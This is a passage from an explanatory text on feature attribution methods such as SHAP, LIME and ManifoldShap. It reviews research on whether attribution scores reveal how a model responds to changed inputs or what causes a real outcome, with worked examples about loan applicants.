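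The calculation is simple when the intervention is on the numbers in the row. The program splices rows as KernelSHAP does, uses a classifier to find the ones that fall inside Z, and averages the model's predictions over those rows only. The user can define Z as the set of points where the estimated density of the data exceeds a threshold, or as the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9 per cent of the data. The user can also train the classifier on real rows and altered copies of them.

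How much credit an unused feature gets depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose columns a and b agree in 90 per cent of rows, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each making up 45 per cent of the data and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each making up 5 per cent. The table gives the scores for (a, b) at (1, 1).

| Method | f = a | g = 11a − 10b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
| Conditional | (0.3, 0.2) | (1.3, −0.8) |
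| ManifoldShap, Z holds all four rows | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
| ManifoldShap, Z excludes rows rarer than 10 per cent | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With a generous boundary, ManifoldShap equals the marginal method, and b, which f does not use, gets no credit. With a strict boundary, b gets even more credit than it does from conditional averaging. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region makes the scores depend less on what the model does away from the data but moves them further from the causal effect of the inputs. They say this trade-off is worst when the data fill only a thin part of the input space, which is also where splicing does the most harm.

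Experiments by Taufiq and colleagues suggest that the compromise can still work well. In the first, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.85, and the model returns x1. They explained 500 predictions and counted how often each method gave the unused x2 the larger score. This never happened with marginal averaging, but it happened in 4 per cent of cases with ManifoldShap and more than 30 per cent with conditional averaging.

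These scores use the true conditional distribution, so a better estimator would not have helped. The conditional score of x2 is 0.85·x2/2, and x1 gets the rest of the prediction. The score of x2 is therefore larger in magnitude when x1 lies between 0 and 0.85·x2, as it does in 32 per cent of rows.

Taufiq and colleagues then altered the model so that it also used x2, but only outside a region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. Marginal averaging now ranked x2 first in more than half the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10 per cent. The researchers count these rankings as errors because the altered model still returns x1 on almost all real data. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves on every row a clerk could type would consider some of the marginal rankings correct.

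They ran similar tests with records of criminal defendants and with crime statistics for American communities. The model used only a feature for race on realistic rows and used other columns on unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most predictions and never ranked those other columns first. The marginal and conditional methods ranked them first more often than race. But the researchers had altered the model outside the same region Z that ManifoldShap used, so the tests could not show what happens when the boundary is in the wrong place.

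### Weighting by density

A boundary treats a row just inside it very differently from a row just outside. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each prediction by the density p of the data at that point, as Taufiq and colleagues report in their account of the method. With a single baseline row x′, the value function is

v(S) = f(x(S), x′(R)) · p(x(S), x′(R)),

where R again stands for the absent features. A second version averages this product over many baseline rows. An impossible row has a density of zero, so the model's answer there has no influence.

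However, the scores now explain f · p instead of f. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model f = exp(x1²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x1²/2) · exp(−x2²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x1 and leaves a function of x2 alone. As a result, x1 scores 0 for every row even though the model uses it, and the whole attribution goes to x2, which the model ignores. Even a model that predicts 1 for everybody would generally get non-zero scores, which would reflect how common the row is.

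### Which axioms survive

Each of these methods calculates Shapley values, so its scores satisfy Shapley's axioms for its own value function. With every method, the scores for a sum of two models also equal the sums of the models' separate scores. The methods differ in what the axioms imply about the model.

| Method | What the scores add up to | Does a feature that the model ignores score zero? |
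| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | Prediction minus average prediction | Yes |
| Conditional | Prediction minus average prediction | Not in general |
| ManifoldShap | Prediction minus average prediction inside Z | Guaranteed only if Z is a box that never excludes a row because of that feature |
| Density-weighted | Prediction times density, minus the same product for the baseline | No |

Here a box means a separate range for each feature. Regions that follow correlated data are not boxes, so the guarantee fails for the data ManifoldShap is meant to handle. Taufiq and colleagues defend the result by arguing that a model should be judged mainly by its behaviour on the data. If the ignored feature helps determine whether a row is realistic, another model could use that feature and still make the same predictions everywhere in Z.

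Symmetry also depends on the data distribution. Two features with equal values that are interchangeable in the model are guaranteed equal scores only if they are also interchangeable in the distribution and, for ManifoldShap, in the region.

### Accumulated local effects

*Accumulated local effects*, a simpler method developed by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, avoids most impossible combinations without estimating the data distribution. It divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, for example incomes between $30,000 and $32,000. For each applicant in that interval, the program queries the model with income set to $30,000 and then to $32,000, leaving her other features unchanged. It averages the differences within each interval, then keeps a running total of the averages across intervals to produce a curve of how the model's output changes with income.

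The method changes one feature of a real row by a small amount, so it never gives a poor applicant's record a millionaire's income. A feature that the model ignores gets a flat curve, however strongly it correlates with the others. But the method describes the model as a whole and doesn't divide a single prediction among the features. It also helps little when two features are nearly identical. For the model 11a − 10b, with continuous and nearly identical a and b, the curves have slopes of 11 and −10. If a and b contain only 0s and 1s, no small change is possible, and the method again creates the impossible row (1, 0).

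### The same data with the arrow reversed

Suppose a perfect estimator made every altered row realistic. In the earlier example, late payments and penalty fees have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that the model uses only the fees. Late payments may lead to fees, or fees may drain people's accounts and lead to late payments. Either process can produce exactly the same joint distribution.

For the applicant whose late payments are 2 standard deviations above average, the conditional score of late payments is 0.8 × 2/2 = 0.8, whether late payments cause the fees or the fees cause late payments. Raising late payments from the average to her level would raise the expected prediction by 1.6 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Marginal averaging gives late payments a score of 0 in both cases.

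More data or a better generative model can't separate the two cases. ManifoldShap's formula could, because the do(·) in its definition can let the other features respond to a change, but the analyst would first have to supply the causal graph.

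## Can a score tell how the model would respond to a changed input?

A claim about how the model's output responds to a changed input doesn't require a causal graph of the world, because the model alone determines what happens when someone changes a number in the input. The marginal calculation consists entirely of such edits, which is why Janzing and colleagues defended it. Of the three causal claims, a score is most likely to support this one.

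### What a marginal score guarantees

The applicant's marginal score for income averages the effect of entering her income into rows that mix her numbers with other people's. It is therefore an average causal effect of one input on the output, but the effect in her own row can be quite different, as with 2a + 3b + 4ab. Her scores always sum to the 18-point gap between her 62 per cent and the average of 80, but they guarantee no other fact about her own prediction.

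They give more if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, one for each feature. Changing an entry then has the same effect in every row, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the marginal score of feature j is

fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

If the bank's model is additive, the −12 for late payments means that replacing the applicant's late-payment entry with the entries of randomly chosen people would raise her prediction by 12 points on average, from 62 to 74. This is true of her own row, but you can't tell from the score what the model would predict if her entry became 0 or 3.

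A linear model allows that inference too, since each score is a weight times the feature's distance from its average. If she has four late payments and the average is one, the weight is −12/3 = −4 points per late payment, and the model would give her 78 per cent if she had none.

Even here the sign of a score can mislead, as it did with LIME's bins. Her income scored −5 only because it is below average. Income has a positive weight in the linear model, so a higher income would help her.

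### Two models with the same score

Most models that people want explained are neither linear nor additive. Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a score reveals about such a model's behaviour near the explained row, for example whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Their answer applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores satisfy Shapley's efficiency axiom, so they add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average.
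- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Integrated Gradients also has them when the model is suitably smooth. This method for neural networks adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained. The result doesn't cover LIME because LIME is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for conditional Shapley values but haven't proved it.

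The earlier models 5x and −5x both give x a score of 0 at x = 0, despite their opposite slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct such pairs for any score. The following example uses two models made of straight pieces that depend on only one feature. That feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the baseline population, and the explained value is 5.

| Feature value | Model A | Model B |
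| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Stays at −1 | Stays at 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Rises from −1 to 1 | Falls from 1 to −1 |
| 6 to 10 | Falls from 1 to −4 | Falls from −1 to −6 |
| Output at 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | −1 | −1 |
| Score at 5 | 1 | 1 |

The output at 5 is one point above the average in both models, so a method that satisfies completeness and linearity must give this feature a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. But a slight increase in the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. We can also give either model any other score by changing the slope of its last piece, which changes the average but leaves the model unchanged between 4 and 6. A score of 1, or of −20, is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the explained value.

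Suppose a reader sees the score of 1 and has to say whether the output rises or falls. Her rule can be as clever as she likes, and it can include a coin toss, but it must treat the two models alike because it receives the same scores from both. If it answers "falls" with probability q, it is right about B with probability q and about A with probability 1 − q. Statisticians would call the second figure the test's specificity (how reliably it accepts "rises" when that is true) and the first its sensitivity (how reliably it detects "falls"). Measured by the model on which the rule does worst, the theorem says that

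specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Somebody who never looked at the score and said "falls" with probability q would achieve exactly 1 − q and q.

The theorem requires some of the baseline data to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and a single training row can be enough. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain functions like A and B. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, easily meet this second condition because every such network is a function made of flat or sloping linear pieces. Tree ensembles can't produce a slope, but they can produce steps, which would work just as well in the example.

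Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help, because the score still depends on the distant baseline. But if the change is small enough, the model's slope at the explained point distinguishes a feature that matters from one that barely matters.

A score of zero also doesn't show that changing a feature would leave the output unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. Such criteria are yes-or-no features, which the theorem doesn't formally cover, but the inference can fail for them too. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise, and we explain the row (1,1) with (0,0) as the baseline. Adding a first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. The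 score for a averages these two changes, so it is 0, and the same is true for b. Yet changing either feature in the explained row from 1 to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

### A family of curves in which the sign misleads

Models A and B were built to cause trouble. To see whether the problem also arises without such design, Bilodeau and colleagues take a family of simple curves,

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x,

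with a fixed n of at least 2 and a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They explain the prediction at x = 1. For a baseline with mean 0, the score and the slope there are

score = a·(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1, slope = n·a − 1.

The slope is positive when a exceeds 1/n, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]). When a is between these thresholds, the score is negative even though raising x raises the output. For example, if n = 2 and X² averages 0.75 over the baseline, the thresholds are 0.5 and 4, so a curve with a = 1 has a slope of +1 and a score of −0.75. About 31 per cent of random draws of a fall between these thresholds. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time whenever E[Xⁿ] is between 1/2 and 1.

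However, this result concerns reading the sign, not how much information the score contains. Anyone who knew that the model belonged to this family, and knew n and the baseline, could solve the first formula for a and always get the slope right. The score misleads readers who don't know what kind of function the model is, as is usual with a black-box model.

### Tests on trained networks

Real models are trained on data, and training might favour functions for which scores are a better guide. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in bacteria, and the age of abalone. Three were sets of small images, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained ten neural networks per dataset from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test inputs per network.

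For each input and feature, they made 20 copies in which only that feature varied, by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran them through the network. This gave them the true answers for two tasks:

- *Recourse*: does increasing the feature raise the output more, on average, than decreasing it?
- *Spurious features*: does the output respond strongly to the feature? "Strongly" meant more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases.

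They then tried to predict the answers from the attributions, taking a high score as evidence that increasing the feature helps, and a large positive or negative score as evidence that the output is sensitive to the feature. They repeated this with 40 cut-offs between high and low scores.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the network's plain slope, SmoothGrad (an average of slopes at slightly perturbed inputs) and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, but they often failed too. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

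These results are strong evidence against the way many people read SHAP scores, but weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative. SHAP would get about the same result on the recourse test even if the model were perfectly linear. When features are spread symmetrically around their averages, half the inputs lie below average, and for those a positive weight produces a negative score. The scores still determine the weights exactly in that case, so the error comes from how the test reads them. Consistent with this explanation, Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the signs of score and weight agree. But both baselines often gave results close to guessing, so misread signs are probably not the full explanation.

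The version of LIME in these tests also differed from the software's default for tables. It drew samples from a narrow normal distribution around the input, so it estimated something close to a slope, which suits tasks about small changes. By default, LIME compares quartiles across the whole range of the data, and the experiment gives no evidence that this would work as well. For images, the features were ten randomly chosen single pixels, whereas LIME normally scores whole patches. Near-chance results for single pixels are weak evidence about whether blanking out a patch would change the classification.

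### Does changing the top features change the decision?

An applicant usually cares less about a slope than about whether the bank's decision would flip. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest can flip a decision. They distinguish two ways a feature's value can be responsible for a decision. The value is *necessary* to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision. It is *sufficient* to the extent that the decision stays the same while the value is held fixed and everything else varies.

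One of their examples shows that a feature's rank may not reveal whether its value is necessary or sufficient for a decision. A model approves an application if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, and the applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1, which gives 0.55. Lowering only x₁ by 0.12 flips the decision, and so does lowering only x₂ to 0.49. Neither value is sufficient for approval, since each feature alone contributes less than 0.5. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the population, the marginal Shapley values are about 0.68 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂. The ranking correctly reflects that a smaller change in x₁ is enough, but a reader who dismissed x₂ would miss that changing it alone can also reverse the decision.

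Mothilal and colleagues used two programs that search for *counterfactual examples*, which are copies of an input changed as little as possible to get a different decision. They took 200 test inputs from each of three datasets about income or credit. To measure necessity, they let the programs change only the first-, second- or third-ranked feature. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the programs change all the others.

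On German-Credit, which has 20 features, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50 per cent, and it was often below 30. Changing features outside the top three almost always flipped the decision. LendingClub's data was different because it includes a loan grade, which the lender assigns from credit scores and other information. LIME ranked this grade first for 98 per cent of inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent, and there was nearly always a change to LIME's top feature that flipped the decision. Sufficiency was close to zero on two datasets. Even for the loan grade, it stayed below 20 per cent with the program that looks for varied counterfactuals.

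Some of these comparisons put the explainers at a disadvantage. Changing seventeen features together gives far more ways to flip a decision than changing one. When the programs had to find eight different counterfactuals, a feature with only a few possible values could not supply them, however influential it was. Low sufficiency is also unsurprising in a model that combines many features. The most useful result is that, within the top three, higher-ranked features were more often necessary. The one exception was LIME's second feature for predicting income, usually the person's education. The rankings therefore give some information about which single edits can flip a decision, but a high rank does not guarantee that a particular edit will.

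Mothilal and colleagues also explained a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 features. LIME ranked the patients' main complaints highest, while SHAP ranked demographic features highest. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped more predictions than changing its top-ranked feature.

### Features that cannot matter

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a more radical criticism, based on logic. They look for minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set guarantees a prediction if, as long as its features keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

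*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no features where x₁ is a switch. If x₁ is 1, the model copies x₂, and if x₁ is 0, it copies x₃. For the row (1,0,1), the output is 0, and the values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee it, so x₃ is irrelevant. When all eight rows are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and +1/8 for x₃. The score for x₃ comes from background rows where x₁ is 0.

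*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a stronger case. Their decision tree has four yes-or-no features and returns 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. The row to explain is (0,0,0,0), for which the output is 0.

| Feature | Shapley value | Change in output if this entry alone becomes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.172 | 0 |
| x₂ | −0.120 | 1 |
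| x₃ | −0.120 | 1 |
| x₄ | −0.120 | 1 |

The feature with the largest score, x₁, is the only one whose value makes no difference to the output here. As long as x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0, the tree returns 0 whatever x₁ is. Sampling error and impossible combinations of feature values can't explain this, because every number in the table is exact and the features are independent.

The score for x₁ is positive because a value of 0 for x₁ makes an output of 1 possible, and knowing that value raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The other three features have negative scores, which together outweigh it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this explanation as a defence of the scores, because x₁ has no role in producing the output of 0 or in changing it. To show that the problem doesn't depend on opposite signs, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at each of their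 16 rows. The table below compares scores by size, ignoring the sign, and its shares of rows are calculated from their counts.

| What happens | Functions with at least one such row | Share of all rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
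| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages for functions look alarming partly because a function counts if just one of its 16 rows is bad. Most of the functions in this census also assign 0s and 1s to rows haphazardly, with far more interaction between features than one would expect in a model trained on loans. In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. The problems are therefore not limited to tiny functions, but the proof doesn't show how often trained models behave this way.

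Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed", but the examples support a narrower conclusion. Relevance is about what guarantees this prediction, while a Shapley value is about how the average output changes as the row's values become known. The switch example shows that the second question is meaningful. Although x₃ is irrelevant at (1,0,1), turning the switch to 0 changes the output only because x₃ is 1. But anyone deciding which entry to change needs an answer about this row, and following the ranking in the four-feature tree would lead them to change the one entry that has no effect.

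### How much does a worst case prove?

The obvious objection to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is that it requires an attribution method to succeed on every model in a very large class. A method that fails on models A and B might still be useful, just as a weather forecast that is right nine days out of ten is useful.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests have to meet the same demand. A test at the 5 per cent level must keep its error rate within that limit for every state of the world that fits the null hypothesis, because the researcher doesn't know which one is real. Someone with a black-box model is in a similar position. They also note that the theorem still holds when there is a limit on how steeply the models can rise or fall. A and B are themselves fairly moderate, since neither has a slope steeper than 1.25.

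Still, the theorem shows only that the score doesn't guarantee how the model would respond to a changed input. How often the score misleads depends on which models training produces, and the evidence on this is mixed. The scores did badly on the recourse and spurious-feature tasks, partly because of how the scores were interpreted in those tests. In the counterfactual experiments, the rankings mostly put the more influential of the top features first.

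With enough knowledge about the model, a score can guarantee how it would respond to a changed input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise by calling an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, and a slope is not informative about differentiable functions in general, but both can become informative under further conditions. Linear models are the clearest case, because a single score determines a feature's weight unless the feature's value in the explained input equals its average.

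A bank that uses an additive model can tell its applicants more with the same list of scores than a bank that uses a large neural network. The second bank could check whether its network is nearly additive by making the same change to one feature in many rows and seeing whether the output always moves by the same amount. But that requires querying the network on changed inputs, and the bank could instead query the change the applicant asked about.

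### Querying the model directly

Querying the model once on the applicant's row with late payments set to zero gives the exact output for that input. A few more queries would show the outputs for one, two and three late payments, and whether any of them crosses the bank's approval threshold.

This often takes fewer model queries than computing the scores. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, getting the correct answers took 20 queries per feature, or 200 for a row with ten features. Their SHAP settings of 100 background rows and 500 sampled patterns could require 50,000 queries for the same row.

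Costs rise when the question covers many possible changes at once. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any increase in a feature, up to a distance δ, can raise the output by ε or more. She knows that the output never changes by more than L per unit. If it rises by ε somewhere in the range, it must lie above its starting level for a distance of ε/L on either side of that point, a stretch of length 2ε/L. Unless the stretch is cut off by the end of the range, a random query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n random queries find it with probability

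1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 0.4 probability of success, so at least one of five queries succeeds 92 per cent of the time. A model that never rises above its starting level can't produce a positive result, so there are no false alarms.

If ten features may change together, a query has to land in the right stretch for all ten, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a 90 per cent chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries. By the same formula, 20 features would take about 200 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no method that relies only on queries can do much better in the worst case. Checking the ten features one at a time would take only about 50 queries, but it would miss an effect that appears only when several features change together.

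Direct queries have other limits. They don't divide the gap between a prediction and the average among the features, so they can't replace scores for someone who wants that breakdown. They also require the user to name a change. An engineer looking for unknown faults may not know what to change, and a ranked list of scores is a reasonable way to choose what to query first. The applicant can't run the bank's model herself, so she depends on the bank to report the result for the retyped row. Even then, the result supports only an input-to-output claim, because the retyped row keeps her present savings.

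## Can a score reveal a cause of the real outcome?

The bank's managers, who are considering payment reminders, want to know whether fewer late payments would lead to more repaid loans. LIME and SHAP query only the model, so the managers can use the scores to answer this only if the model's output depends on late payments in the same way as repayment does, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

### A score of 3 without an effect, and an effect with a score of 0

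Suppose job insecurity, Z, makes people pay late and default on their loans, but paying late does not itself cause default. Z has mean 0 and variance 1. A customer's late payments, measured from the average, are X = Z + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, and the bank's loss on her loan is Y = 2Z. All these variables are normally distributed, and the bank records X but not Z.

Half of the variance of X comes from Z, so the best guess at Z is X/2, and the most accurate model that predicts Y from X is f(x) = x. For a customer with x = 3, SHAP gives late payments a score of 3, and customers like her do cost the bank 3 on average. But a reminder that brought her late payments down to 0 wouldn't change the bank's loss, because her job would be as insecure as before. Z is a confounder, and the model uses X because X carries information about Z.

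Mediators cause the opposite error. Suppose each unit of exercise lowers a person's weight by one unit, apart from noise, and her health risk is twice her weight. Exercise and the noise both have variance 1. A model that receives exercise and weight predicts the risk perfectly as 2 × weight and ignores exercise. The marginal Shapley value of exercise is therefore 0 for everybody, although each unit lowers the risk by 2. (The conditional score changes by −1 per unit, half the true effect.)

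The score of 0 is correct as the *direct effect* of exercise, meaning its effect if weight were held fixed. It misleads only readers who want the *total effect*, which also includes the effect exercise has by changing weight.

| Feature of interest | Features in the model | Variance explained | Change in score per unit | True total effect per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | Late payments | 50% | 1 | 0 |
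| Late payments | Late payments, job insecurity | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise | Exercise | 50% | −2 | −2 |
| Exercise | Exercise, weight | 100% | 0 | −2 |

In both examples, adding a second feature raises the explained variance from 50 to 100 per cent. The added feature corrects the causal interpretation for late payments but makes it wrong for exercise, so an analyst can't use accuracy to decide which features to include.

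We can't tell from the data either, just as we couldn't tell whether late payments lead to penalty fees or the reverse. If we record inactivity instead of exercise and put every variable on the same scale, the two examples have the same joint distribution.

### When the model's response matches the real effect

Let C stand for all the features other than X. Pearl's adjustment formula gives the effect of an intervention on X as

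E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = average over C of E[ Y | X = x, C ],

where the average runs over the values of C in the whole population. The formula holds if the features in C block every confounding path between X and Y and if none of them is a mediator or a collider (a collider can create a correlation between its causes).

*Partial dependence*, a standard tool, performs the same calculation with a model. It sets X to x in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. If the model is close to the true conditional mean, E[Y | X, C], the result is close to the right-hand side of the formula. The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out this match in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Partial dependence is also the marginal value function for a single feature, v({X}), so one of the quantities used to compute a SHAP score can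 be a causal effect on the real outcome.

Only the requirement about the model's accuracy can be tested on held-out data. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, list the usual assumptions for estimating effects without an experiment and note that observational data alone cannot rule out hidden confounders. They also require that every value of X can occur with every combination of the other features. If nobody with a secure job ever pays late, the model's prediction for a late payer with a secure job is extrapolation.

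In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) take on the easier task of finding out whether a feature is a direct cause at all. Their measure switches a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in each row, holds the other features fixed, and averages the change in the prediction. They assume that the model has learned the exact probabilities, that independence in the data always reflects the causal graph rather than a coincidence, that the data include every relevant variable, and that no feature is an effect of the outcome. Under these assumptions, the average change is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause. The analyst has to know which features come before the outcome, but not how the features affect one another.

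The measure correctly gives zero for exercise, which isn't a direct cause of the risk. In practice, a trained model rarely gives exactly zero, so somebody has to choose a threshold for treating a score as zero.

Hidden variables make the result much less useful to the bank. In the first example, Cheng and colleagues would classify late payments as a "proxy" of a hidden direct cause, and they accept proxies as substitutes for the cause. This suits their purpose of letting experts judge whether a model relies on sensible things, but it is the wrong answer for managers who want to change the feature. The theorem also allows some false positives, which are neither causes nor proxies. An independence test removes some of these, the ones that have no correlation with the outcome on their own.

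### What a Shapley value needs beyond partial dependence

The marginal Shapley value of X averages many differences of the form

f(x, c) − f(x′, c),

where x is the person's own value, x′ comes from a background row, and c is a set of values for the other features. If the conditions above hold for X, each difference is the real average effect of having x rather than x′ among people with the values c.

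But the difference can match a real effect only if people with the values in c exist. Partial dependence takes c from one real row at a time, so they do. In SHAP's spliced rows, c may combine one person's savings with another person's debts. If such combinations never occur, there is no real effect to match, even if the model is accurate everywhere in the data. This problem doesn't arise with an additive model, because the difference is the same for every c.

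People also compare scores within a list, which requires the conditions to hold for every feature in it. In the second example, they hold for weight, since exercise is neither a mediator nor a collider between weight and risk, but they fail for exercise, because weight mediates its effect on risk. So only the weight score gives a total effect, and nothing in the output indicates this. Whenever one feature in a model affects another that matters to the outcome, at least one score will leave out part of a total effect. For example, the bank's model includes both late payments and savings, and late payments reduce savings through penalty fees.

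Even when all the conditions hold, the score is an effect relative to the baseline, not the effect of one fewer late payment.

### Customers who report more bugs

Dillon and colleagues illustrate their warning with a company that wants its subscribers to renew. They train a boosted-tree model to predict renewals, and SHAP ranks the discount offered, ad spend and the number of bugs reported as the three most important features. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This helps the company forecast its revenue, but it isn't a good reason to release buggier software. A natural explanation is that people who depend on a product use it more, so they find more bugs, and are also more likely to renew.

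Ad spend also illustrates how a confounder can be in the data and still not get its proper weight in the model. When several features carry the same information, a model with a penalty on complexity may rely on whichever one summarizes that information best, whether or not that feature is a cause.

*Double machine learning* deals with this by treating the effect of one chosen feature as the target, instead of reading it off a model built for prediction:

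1. Train a model to predict the outcome from the confounders alone, and record its errors on held-out rows.
2. Train another model to predict the chosen feature from the same confounders, and record those errors too.
3. Regress the outcome errors on the feature errors. The slope is the estimated effect.

The errors in the feature are the part of its variation that the confounders don't explain. If the errors in the outcome rise and fall with the errors in the feature, the confounders can't be the reason.

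To see how double machine learning works, suppose late payments do some harm of their own, so that Y = 2Z + 0.5X. If the bank has recorded job insecurity, the best prediction of X from Z is Z, and subtracting it from X leaves the noise. The best prediction of Y from Z is 2.5Z, and subtracting it from Y leaves half the noise. Regressing what is left of Y on what is left of X gives a slope of 0.5, the true effect. If the bank has no record of Z, it can't subtract these predictions, and a plain regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1.5. The same problem would arise with the bug reports if the company didn't know how much each customer depended on the product.

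The analyst must also know which features are confounders. If she lists weight as a confounder of exercise, the procedure subtracts the whole effect and returns 0, just as SHAP did. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes the estimation as a second step after a causal graph, and different graphs give different results. Analysts often check a graph by adding a random extra cause, which shouldn't change the estimate. That check wouldn't reveal the missing Z, because adding an unrelated variable leaves the slope at 1.5.

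*Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) applied both kinds of tool to a real retail dataset and found that double machine learning with several confounders gave the correct sign of the causal effect.

### Scores compared with known causes

Researchers seldom know the true causes in real data, so most tests use simulations. *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, simulated asset prices, loan defaults and fraud. Each simulation had two features that caused the outcome and two or three that didn't. It also had hidden factors, such as market sentiment, that affected both the outcome and some features. In the fraud data, the non-causal features were consequences of fraud, such as a locked account.

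Despite its title, the preprint reports fairly good results for SHAP. With boosted trees, about 98 per cent of the features SHAP ranked in the top two were true causes, compared with 100 per cent for the trees' built-in importance measure.

| Simulation | Share of SHAP's top two that were causes | Average score of causes relative to non-causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset prices | 97.9% | 4.0 |
| Loan defaults | 98.8% | 4.4 |
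| Fraud | 98.4% | 3.2 |

Three methods based on slopes found the causes only 41 to 50 per cent of the time, about the same as picking features at random. Their figures are identical, probably because a tree's output is flat between splits and has no useful slope. These results are therefore little evidence of how the methods would do on a smooth model.

SHAP succeeded because the real causes were in the data and predicted the outcome better than the non-causes did. In the late-payment example, the cause is missing from the data, so SHAP would rank a non-cause first every time. The simulation's design also set the strength of the hidden factors, and a stronger factor would have produced a worse result. The experiment used only one random seed. Even in this experiment, the non-causes received a quarter to a third of the causes' average score, which could mislead someone who wants to know whether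 each feature matters at all.

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, conclude that in general a Shapley value doesn't reflect a variable's causal relationship with the outcome. They prove this with an example. The outcome T is the sum of three independent variables, A, B and C, and a noise term, all with variance 4. Another variable, S, is the sum of the same three variables and a separate noise term, also with variance 4. S is neither a cause nor an effect of T. For example, T might be how much of a loan someone repays, and S another lender's rating of her that depends on the same three facts.

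Ma and Tourani score each variable by how much it adds to R², averaged over all orders in which the variables can be added. Alone, A explains 25 per cent of the variance of T, while S explains 56 per cent because it contains information about all three causes. S adds nothing once A, B and C are included, but it adds enough in the other orders to score 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each true cause.

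These scores describe a whole dataset and assume the best possible prediction from each subset of variables, much as conditional Shapley values do. The marginal score of S would instead be 0, because the best model of T from all four variables is A + B + C, which ignores S. The example is therefore a strong argument against reading conditional scores as causes but a weak one against reading marginal scores that way, which fails for other reasons.

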